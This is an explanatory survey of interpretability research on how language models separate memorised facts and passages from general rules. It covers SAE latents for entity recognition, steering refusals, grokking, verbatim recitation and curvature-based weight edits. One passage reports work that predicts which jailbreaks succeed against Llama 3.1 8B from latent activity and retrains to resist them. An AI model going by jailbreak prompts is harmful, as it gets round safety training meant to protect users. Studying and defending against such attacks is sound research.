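The team wanted latents that work for all four entity types, so they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the types. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones, but on 50% of known songs and 45% of unknown ones. Its scores are 0.8 and 0.05, so it ranks below a latent that scores 0.5 on every type. The team also excluded latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

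The latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for known entities fires on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The top latent for unknown entities fires on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then tried the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and repeated the whole analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the shares of song titles on which each latent fired:

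| Latent for | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| known entities | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent in Gemma 2 2B, so the two latents do not give a clear yes-or-no signal. Some titles may also have appeared in the training data in another context.

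The latents might only track how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous title is easier to guess than the end of an invented one. To test this, the team correlated the latents' activity on web text with the probability the model gave each token. The strongest correlation was 0.067. However, a latent that fires rarely can't correlate strongly with token probability, even if it favours predictable tokens. If a latent fires on 0.6% of tokens, and those tokens are on average 30 percentage points more predictable than the rest, the correlation is still only about 0.06 (assuming the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4). Comparing known and unknown names that are equally predictable would be a better test.

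### Steering refusals and invented answers

Gemma's chat version sometimes declines to answer questions about entities it doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues steered it by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities of each type.

Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, including one about LeBron James's birthplace, which it otherwise answers correctly. Editing the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced refusals, while adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

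Steering works in the chat model even though the SAEs were trained on the base model, which has had no training in refusing. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had, which would also be a kind of transfer, from one set of weights to another.

The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and steering this strongly can cause errors. Without steering, Gemma's output about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, gave his birthplace as Berlin. Gemma declined to answer at strengths of 200 and 300, but at 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, its output wrongly described him as a professional soccer player.

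The directions also affect how the model recalls facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma combines a name's tokens at the last one, as Pythia does with athletes' names, and that later attention heads move facts from there to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduces their attention even when the name is known, and adding the known-entity direction increases it. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than each of ten random latents did. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than only one of ten random latents did, although the second-best latent lowered it significantly more than nine did.

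### Recognition without the fact

Gemma normally declines to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player. Adding the known-entity direction made it answer that he is a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The model had no birth date to retrieve, so the latent can have signalled only that one was available.

A latent that fires on both LeBron James and *12 Angry Men* can't contain a birthplace or a director. If it is either on or off, it carries at most one bit, while specifying a birth date within a 40-year span takes about 14 bits. A general latent can therefore indicate that the model has stored facts about an entity without containing any of those facts.

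Recognition also depends on memorisation. No rule about film titles separates *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men", so the network must have stored something about the real title. The network uses the recognition signal in the same way for players, films and songs, since the same response is appropriate for any unfamiliar name.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work similarly. Lindsey and colleagues concluded from attribution graphs that Haiku declines by default when asked about a person, and that latents for known entities suppress this default for people such as Michael Jordan. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Haiku declined to answer a question about the made-up Michael Batkin, but invented an answer when the researchers injected signals of familiarity.

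With a default like this, Haiku declines unless something marks a name as familiar, so it doesn't need to detect that a name is new. This can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name can suppress the refusal even when Haiku lacks the information to answer.

A model can also store wrong information about a familiar name. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post inspired by the Haiku result, the model confidently associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai in Arabic. Steering with transcoder latents still worked, so successful steering doesn't show that the stored answer is correct.

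Ferrando and colleagues found another latent, in the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, that comes closer to predicting errors. It fires on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They measured it just before the model answered questions about films, cities and songs, excluding questions it refused to answer. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the latent was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. This makes it useful across several subjects, but far from a reliable test of whether the model knows a fact.

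### Answerable questions in five datasets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 that show whether the model can answer a question from the information it has. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Example of an answerable question | Example of an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | a birth date that the passage gives | a school year that the passage doesn't give |
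| IDK | where deaths occurred, when the passage names Singapore | where an arrest took place, when the passage names no place |
| BoolQ | a yes-or-no question that the passage settles | a yes-or-no question that it doesn't settle |
| Equations | n / v, given n and v | n × t, given n and u |
| Celebrities | the age of the actor Gerard Butler | the age of "Tania Scott" |

They selected latents on 2,000 SQuAD questions, half of them answerable, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31. For each promising latent, they fitted only a scale and an offset to turn its activity at the last token into a prediction. They compared these latents with linear probes, classifiers that weight each entry of the residual stream vector separately.

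On other SQuAD questions, the best latents at layer 31 were about 80% accurate and the linear probe about 90%. The probe had an advantage because it had thousands of weights trained on this dataset.

Results on the other datasets were inconsistent. Several latents and the probe did well on equations at layer 31, but much worse at layer 20. A few latents matched the probe on IDK. Some also did fairly well on celebrities, where the probe did badly, but performance on BoolQ was poor. Selecting latents on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made many results considerably worse. The researchers suggested this might be because BoolQ's unanswerable questions all come from pairing a question with the passage for a similar question, and so represent only one kind of missing information.

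At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found accurate latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, where the latents that did best on SQuAD had failed. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on other datasets. The poor transfer is therefore partly a failure of the search, because results on SQuAD alone couldn't be used to identify the latents that would work elsewhere.

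### Why recognition transfers better

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams chose their latents. Ferrando and colleagues used examples from all four entity types and required a latent to work on each, whereas Heindrich and colleagues used one dataset and tested on the rest. Here are two imaginary latents for answerability, with invented accuracies:

| | SQuAD | Equations | Celebrities | Lowest |
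|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 82% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Latent B | 76% | 74% | 72% | 72% |

Selecting on SQuAD gives latent A, which transfers badly. Ranking latents by their lowest accuracy gives latent B, but B's 72% on celebrities wouldn't show that it works on a new subject, because the celebrity data helped to select it. Both teams could test more fairly by leaving out one dataset or entity type at a time, choosing the latent on the others and measuring it on the one left out. Ferrando and colleagues came closest to this, reporting that their latents still separate known from unknown names in sentences about companies, landmarks and fantasy places.

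The tasks also differ in what the model has to work out. Recognising a player's name is much like recognising a film's, and the evidence is in the name itself. Whether a question is answerable depends on how it relates to other information. For an equation, the model has to check whether the prompt defines a variable, and for SQuAD it has to compare the question with a passage. For the celebrity questions, the article gives no ages, so the model has to recognise the name.

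A known-entity latent might therefore do well on the celebrity questions and be useless for equations. This would explain why the celebrity questions have good latents that aren't found using SQuAD, and it would be easy to check by running Ferrando and colleagues' latents on Heindrich and colleagues' data. Heindrich and colleagues attribute the latents' inconsistent transfer to the SAE's training objective and feature splitting. If so, Gemma could have a single signal for answerability that the SAE splits across several latents. However, the linear probes also transferred inconsistently, and they don't depend on the SAE, which makes it less likely that Gemma has a single strong signal.

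### Typos and the limits of generalisation

Instead of asking what one latent means on new inputs, researchers can measure how well the whole dictionary copes with them. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, argue that unfamiliar inputs activate more latents and have larger reconstruction errors. They combine the two into an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x′‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

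Here s is the SAE's median error on its training data, z_i is the activity of latent i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which it fires. The logarithm gives rare latents more weight. At an activity of 1, a latent that fires on one example in 1,000 adds about 6.9 to the score, while one that fires on half the examples adds 0.

They first tested this on a small GPT-2-style model with 25 million parameters, trained on TinyStories one character at a time. Those stories contain almost no typos, so typos are a clear case of unfamiliar input. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more latents were active in layer 6 than on the clean text. They then measured how well the score separated texts with typos from clean ones. The figures are the probability that a random text with typos scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

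| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance (how far a vector is from typical ones) | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy (the model's uncertainty) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Suresh and colleagues got nearly identical results from SAEs trained from different random initialisations. Individual latents often don't reappear when an SAE is retrained, but the energy score doesn't depend on any particular one.

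Their evidence about performance comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. The number of active latents rose as the researchers added typos. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-thinking-nano lost accuracy too, but the researchers had no access to those models' activations.

Memorisation could explain part of the drop, because models may have seen MMLU questions during training and typos might disrupt recall of a stored answer. Suresh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models have already seen. With typos in 75% of words, GPT-4o mini lost 5.8 percentage points on this version, compared with 13.3 on the original. Memorising some of the original questions would produce such a difference, but the evidence is only suggestive because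 the two versions also contain different questions.

The high figures in the table measure how well the energy score detects typos, not how well it predicts when a model will fail to generalise. A model could interpret a misspelt word correctly even if its activations looked unusual. In the accuracy results, errors and extra latents both increase with more typos, but this doesn't show that the questions with the highest scores are the ones the model gets wrong.

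Suresh and colleagues come closer to predicting how a model behaves when given jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. A classifier using only a count of extra active latents predicted which jailbreaks would succeed against Llama 3.1 8B with 67.8% accuracy. They also retrained the model to make its latent activity on successful jailbreaks more like its activity on unsuccessful ones, which reduced the success rate from 46% to 7%. This suggests that the activity matters for refusals, although changing so many latents at once doesn't show which ones are responsible.

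A high energy score can also come from the SAE. The small model and its SAE were trained on the same clean stories, so neither had seen typos. One could test this by training the model on text with typos and fitting the SAE only to clean text. If the model then handled typos well but the score stayed high, the score would be measuring the SAE's limits rather than the model's.

### Circuits across examples and tasks

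Researchers can also test transfer on groups of units instead of single latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines whether the units that matter for one example of a task also matter for other examples (consistency), and whether they matter more for that task than for others (specificity). The tasks include addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers estimated how much every unit contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the units that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples.

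They measured consistency as the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. For specificity, they switched off the task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from switching off the circuits of other tasks. Across five models, the main results with one of their two methods for scoring units were:

| Units | Median consistency | Average specificity |
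|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Whole layers recur from one example to the next because nearly every task needs them, so removing the circuit for addition harms performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions does. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur across examples.

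The researchers tested SAE latents only in Gemma 2 2B. The latents were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about as specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the model's original accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Low consistency doesn't mean that a model memorised each answer separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, appears to add using a table of 100 pairs of last digits. If all pairs are equally common, each entry is useful for only 1% of sums, so none could reach the 50% threshold, even though the table gives the right last digit for sums the model has never seen. A known-entity latent could also recur in most questions about famous people without showing how the model stores any of the answers.

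The scoring method also matters a good deal. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and layers had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared units) to 1 (identical circuits). With a single method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit may therefore fail to transfer because of how researchers selected it, just as Heindrich and colleagues' results depended on how they selected latents.

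### Two ways to recognise a name

Even perfect transfer would not show how Gemma computes its known-entity signal. Earlier layers might contain a separate detector for every familiar name, all writing in the same direction. Or they might retrieve whatever facts they can about any name, and the latent might respond to how much they retrieve. The larger MLP outputs for known athletes in Pythia are consistent with this second possibility but don't establish it.

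Whether the latent depends on a name detector or on retrieved facts, it would fire on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, stay silent on "20 Angry Men" and work for types of entity that weren't used to select it. A transfer test can't distinguish these mechanisms because it measures how broadly the latent responds, which would be the same for both. Ablating the neurons that retrieve facts about James, while leaving any detector for his name intact, could distinguish them. The latent should stay on if it depends on the name detector and switch off if it depends on the facts. This ablation would be hard to do without side effects if Gemma, like Pythia, spreads its facts over many neurons that also have other functions.

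## Networks that store exceptions alongside a rule

An SAE or transcoder can separate memorisation from generalisation only if the network keeps them at least partly apart, and it may not. A network that forms plurals by adding "s" still has to store "children". It could do this in dedicated parts or by adjusting the parts that apply the rule. *Reason to Rote* investigates this by training small transformers on tasks with a clear rule, with some of the training answers replaced by wrong ones. No rule predicts the wrong answers, so a network that gives them must have memorised them.

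One task is four-digit addition, such as "3012+2473=", with 40,000 sums for training and 10,000 for validation. The researchers corrupted 2%, 5% or 10% of the training sums, using wrong answers that differ from the true ones in every digit. The other task asks about invented people, for example "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The network has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew, whose crush is Helen. They corrupted 5% or 10% of the 6,400 training questions for this task. The share corrupted made little difference, so most of the analysis uses 5%.

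By the end of training, the networks answered nearly all unseen questions correctly and gave the memorised wrong answer to nearly all the corrupted ones. Most of these results concern only the first token of the answer, which is either a person's name or the first digit of a sum.

### The correct answer is still computed

Early in training, the addition network gave correct answers even to the corrupted sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers for them. By step 4,000 it answered close to 100% of them correctly. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers.

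On corrupted sums, the trained network still often computes the correct first digit before giving the memorised wrong one. The researchers read off a prediction after each of its four layers, as if that layer were the last. After the third layer, the prediction was the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network completed the correct answer almost perfectly. A larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B retrained from scratch on the addition task, also computed the correct digit before overwriting it.

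*Reason to Rote* uses edge attribution patching to find the circuits involved. An edge is a connection from one attention head or MLP layer to a later one. Patching replaces what an edge carries on one prompt with what it carries on another, then measures how the score of the original answer changes. Testing every edge this way would be slow, so the method estimates each effect by multiplying the change in activity by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that activity.

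The researchers extracted circuits that recovered 90% to 99% of the difference in the answer's score between the original prompt and a substitute. For example, if the answer scores 10 on the original prompt, 2 on the substitute and 9.2 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 7.2 of the 8-point difference, or 90%. The researchers used unseen questions to find the generalisation circuit and corrupted training examples to find the memorisation circuit. The generalisation circuit overlapped substantially with the memorisation circuit and was often contained entirely in it.

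This overlap is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. The memorisation circuit for addition needed very many edges, and a circuit with 90% of all edges would contain about 90% of any other circuit by chance. The edges also connect whole heads and MLP layers, so two computations could use the same layer but different neurons in it.

Interventions give better evidence. A network could give a memorised wrong answer about Adam's mentor without representing that the mentor is Drew. The researchers trained linear probes to detect Drew in the residual stream, then removed the directions the probes used. This made the memorised answers substantially less likely, especially at layer 2, though it harmed answers to unseen questions more. The network therefore retrieves a memorised answer partly through an intermediate step of the rule.

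*Reason to Rote* also concludes that the memories are spread over many inputs and intermediate results rather than stored in a lookup table, which it argues would fail completely if part of its key were missing. In the addition network, disabling the attention heads that read the thousands digits greatly harmed correct addition but had a smaller effect on memorised answers. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits had a similar effect on memorised answers but only mildly harmed correct addition.

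That rules out a table that needs an exact match, but not one that tolerates partial matches. In the Hebbian layer that Garcia and colleagues built by hand, the response is the square of the similarity between query and key. A query with a similarity of 0.75 to a stored key would produce 56% of the full response, so losing part of the key would weaken the memory without erasing it.

### Outlier heuristics

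To see what changes inside the MLP layers, the researchers compared the finished addition network with itself at step 1,000, before it had memorised the wrong answers. They copied the earlier activity of one neuron at a time into the finished network and measured how much this weakened a memorised answer.

For the corrupted sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true answer is 7564), the most influential neuron fires strongly when the sum is between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. During memorisation, its activity on other sums became noisier but kept largely the same pattern. But on this sum, its activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the network output 6108. *Reason to Rote* calls such changes "outlier heuristics". The neuron still applies a rough rule about the size of the sum, with a few exceptions.

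Restoring the earlier activity of whole MLP layers sharply weakened the memorised answers and had little effect on unseen sums. The changes in activity are therefore necessary for memorisation in this network, and the rule works without them. It is less clear how far this extends to language models, where exceptions such as irregular plurals occur in many different sentences.

### How a transcoder could describe the shift

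A transcoder could describe this neuron on 3536 + 4028 in several ways. Suppose it has a general latent for sums in the neuron's ranges, with a decoder direction of length 1:

| Description | Active latents | Total activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent at 2.07, with no exception | 1 | 2.07 | 3.57 |
| General latent at 2.07, and a second latent that subtracts 1.89 | 2 | 3.96 | 0 |
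| General latent at 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |

Researchers would prefer the second description, because it shows a rule and a separate correction. But it has the highest sparsity penalty, and it doesn't match the network, which has one neuron with low activity. The third description is accurate and has a low sparsity penalty, but only someone who knows what the latent's activity should have been would recognise a value of 0.18 as an exception.

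To capture the shift, a latent would have to be strongly active on other pairs with the same total, such as 3535 + 4029, and nearly inactive on 3536 + 4028. Restoring the corresponding activity in the original network should then move the answer back towards 7564. A researcher without an earlier copy of the network could still do this by estimating from similar inputs what the rule would give.

The transcoder might also miss the exception, as in the first description. An error of 3.57 on one of 40,000 training sums adds only about 0.00009 to the average loss. If the transcoder were trained on new sums, its training data would not include the exception. *Reason to Rote* uses neither SAEs nor transcoders, but these small networks would be good for testing them because the researchers know which answers are exceptions.

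### Memorising first in modular addition

The networks in *Reason to Rote* learned the rule before the exceptions, but some networks first memorise their training data and learn the rule much later, which is called grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where the numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

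The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network turns each number into positions on several circles. For a number a, it represents cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2π/113 times a whole number called the frequency. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs using identities such as

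cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then scores each possible answer c with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over five frequencies w. Each cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. No wrong answer can score nearly as well as the correct one on all five frequencies.

Because they knew this algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure the rule and the memorised answers separately. They split the network's output into frequency components. Restricted loss is the loss when only the components for the five key frequencies remain, so it measures how well the rule works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those components are removed, so it measures how well the network does without the rule. Removing them barely affects the memorised answers.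 A memorised answer to one pair is a spike on the grid of pairs, and a spike contains all frequencies equally, so removing a few dozen of the 12,769 components takes away less than 1% of it.

| Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | rises | starts to fall |
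| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

In the middle period, the network still answers the training pairs correctly, but its answers depend more and more on the rule. Its performance on unseen pairs improves suddenly only later, when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removes the rest of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or a similar form of regularisation, these networks never showed this delayed improvement, known as grokking.

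*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the memorising and generalising solutions are related in two-layer networks trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a mixture of 11 frequencies, which grow at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate starts out large, with input and output weights that are already well aligned. During memorisation, all the frequencies are still growing, and the network has what the paper calls a "perturbed Fourier solution". Weight decay then removes the other frequencies from each neuron. On this account, the memorised answers and the rule share the same neurons from the start, and the network generalises once those neurons lose their extra frequencies.

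In wide networks trained on all the pairs, the neurons together used all 11 frequencies. Removing "unused" frequencies from the output wouldn't isolate memorisation in such a network, because there would be none. He and colleagues instead measured how concentrated each neuron was on a single frequency. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) gives another reason for caution. After grokking, a transformer had 98.5% of the strength of its number vectors in five frequencies, but ordinary MLP networks had only about 75%, and the remaining quarter may not be memorisation.

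The networks of He and colleagues also make it unclear which inputs count as unseen. They add the vectors for the two numbers before doing anything else, so they can't distinguish 3 + 8 from 8 + 3, and a network that has memorised one also gets the other right. With 75% of the pairs in the training data, a network that has memorised them gets roughly 72% of the test pairs right before it has learned any general rule.

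Published SAE or transcoder studies of grokked networks are hard to find and may not exist. Such a study would be useful because the restricted and excluded losses provide an independent measure of generalisation and memorisation. One could fit one transcoder at epoch 1,400 and another after epoch 14,000. If both had narrow latents for particular pairs of numbers, those latents would be weak evidence of memorisation, since only the earlier network depends on it. It is similarly unclear whether Haiku's lookup-table features indicate memorisation, and this is harder to check because nobody knows the true algorithm in Haiku.

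### Recited passages

The networks described so far memorise short answers. Language models can also recite long passages from their training data word for word, which is called verbatim memorisation. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that this kind of memorisation depends heavily on ordinary language modelling.

Researchers continued training two copies of each Pythia model on data that differed only in whether it included certain new passages. The passages came from web text published after Pythia's original training data, and the copy trained without them served as a control. Later and larger versions of Pythia memorised longer stretches. Passages with their tokens shuffled were usually harder to memorise, which suggests that knowledge of normal text helps with memorisation.

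In the smallest model, the control could already predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens. For the other tokens, Huang and colleagues took internal states from the model that had memorised the passage and copied them into the control. This could make the control produce the next token or two, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the interventions that produced a memorised token still worked when the layer used the control's own attention or MLP weights. In a few early layers, the share fell to around 30%, so those layers probably hold more of what is specific to the passage.

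The model may therefore memorise some tokens and fill in the rest as it would in any other text. The verb latents that contributed to Gemma's completion of the MIT licence fit this account. An SAE latent that fires throughout a recited passage could easily be one that the model also uses for text it hasn't memorised.

This makes memorised text hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, which had memorised 50-token continuations. After two of these methods, the original prompts still produced 22% of the continuations in full, and slightly altered prompts produced 56%. A third method, which removes neurons, worked better but often made the model repeat itself.

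### Steering with random latents

In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) tried to reduce recitation by steering Gemma with one SAE latent at a time, at various layers and strengths. They asked the model for the opening lines of 40 well-known books and measured how much of the real text it reproduced in the right order. To check that it could still write properly, they also had it paraphrase 50 sentences from news articles.

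They report that steering suppressed memorised text with minimal loss of performance, although there was a trade-off between suppression and fluency. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) similarly evaluates interventions by how much verbatim text they prevent and how useful the model remains.

However, Suri and colleagues chose the latents at random to avoid favouring any they already had ideas about, so their result doesn't show that the SAE had found where Gemma stores the books. Almost any disturbance may interrupt recitation. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it recites 50 tokens without error 61% of the time. At 95% per token, this falls to 8%. A paraphrase, by contrast, can still be good with a few unexpected words.

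A more informative experiment would intervene on latents that fire on recited passages, and separately on random latents chosen to disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same amount. If the first intervention suppressed recitation much more, those latents would probably have some specific role in it. Even then, they might signal that the passage is familiar, as the known-entity latents do for names, rather than encode the passage itself.

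### What reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses an SAE to describe memorised examples. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other.

They measured memorisation without the SAE. For each of two datasets, they trained 25 reward models on different parts of the data, so that 20 models trained on each pair and five did not. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models rank it correctly minus the average probability that the other five do.

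Verhoeven and colleagues then took the language model from which they had built the reward models and trained an SAE with only 32 latents on the differences between its representations of the two responses in each pair. They also trained the latents to predict how well the reward models had memorised a pair or generalised to it. GPT-5 wrote descriptions of the latents. In the PRISM dataset, the pairs that needed the most memorisation were those in which people had preferred a brief response, sometimes a single word. The reward models did well on unseen pairs when people had preferred a long, neutral response that did what the user asked. In the other dataset, the differences were much less clear.

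The PRISM result looks like another case of memorising exceptions to a rule. The reward models learned that longer responses are usually better and had to memorise many of the pairs where this was wrong. But they also relied heavily on memorisation for pairs where people had strongly preferred one response, which ought to be easy.

This SAE describes only the data. It never received the reward models' activations, so a latent for brief responses can't show where or how a reward model stores the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues say that their results aren't causal estimates of the models' inner workings. The memorisation score is still valuable because it comes from removing examples and retraining, and researchers could use it to check latents from a reward model's own layers.

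### Separating directions in the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) decomposes a network's weights. The method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

For a single memorised example, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change to the weights destroys the memory. But each memory has its own directions, and moving along them hardly affects other examples. Averaged over a large dataset, these directions look flat. Directions that many examples use keep a moderate curvature. Some invented numbers show the effect:

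| What the direction is used for | Share of examples | Curvature on those examples | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Addition | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| One memorised passage | 0.001% | 100 | 0.001 |

Computing the full curvature of a large model is impossible in practice, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, they find the main patterns in its inputs and the main patterns in the gradients at its output. Each combination of an input pattern and an output pattern is a component of the matrix, and its curvature is the product of the two patterns' strengths. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. For instance, if the input strengths are 3 and 1 and the output strengths are 4 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. These add up to 20,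 so keeping 60% of the total leaves only the first component.

They applied this to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and compared it with two other edits. BalancedSubnet uses a list of passages the model should forget to learn which weights to remove. That list did not include the historical quotes. The SVD edit keeps the largest components of a weight matrix without considering the loss.

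| | Unedited | Curvature | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotes recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity (prediction error on ordinary text) | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

The curvature edit removed most recitation, including of passages that nobody had identified beforehand. But the SVD edit did almost as well, so in this model much of the benefit may come from removing weak components of any kind. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1B version, where 27.7% of the quotes survived it, compared with 39.6% for SVD. Both edits raised perplexity by nearly a fifth. The researchers also needed some known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

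An image classifier trained with 10% random labels reproduced 81.6% of the wrong labels before the edit and 3.5% after it. Its accuracy on those images rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Like the addition network in *Reason to Rote*, the classifier still contained the general rule alongside the memorised exceptions. The edit could separate the two even though the exceptions probably weren't stored in dedicated neurons, because a direction in the weights can involve many neurons.

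### Why arithmetic suffered

The edited language model kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in a supplied text. It kept only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a supplied text, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model gave exactly the same reasoning as the original until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

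Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many arithmetic problems, or precise calculation may need directions that the model rarely uses for other text. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares this to people's reliance on multiplication tables.

The second explanation does not require the model to have memorised any sums. In the invented table, a cut-off of 0.1 removes the direction for addition along with the memorised passage, even if addition is a general rule, because few examples use that direction. This is realistic, since just 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B do much of its addition. The results for facts also fit this explanation, because accuracy changed little for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the link between companies and their chief executives, which was among the rarest.

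Average curvature therefore seems to separate what a model uses often from what it uses rarely, which includes some general skills as well as memorised passages. One could test this by training two models that differ only in how much arithmetic their data contains, with no sum repeated, and applying the same edit to both. If the edit damaged arithmetic less in the model trained on more of it, rarity would explain the damage better than memorisation.
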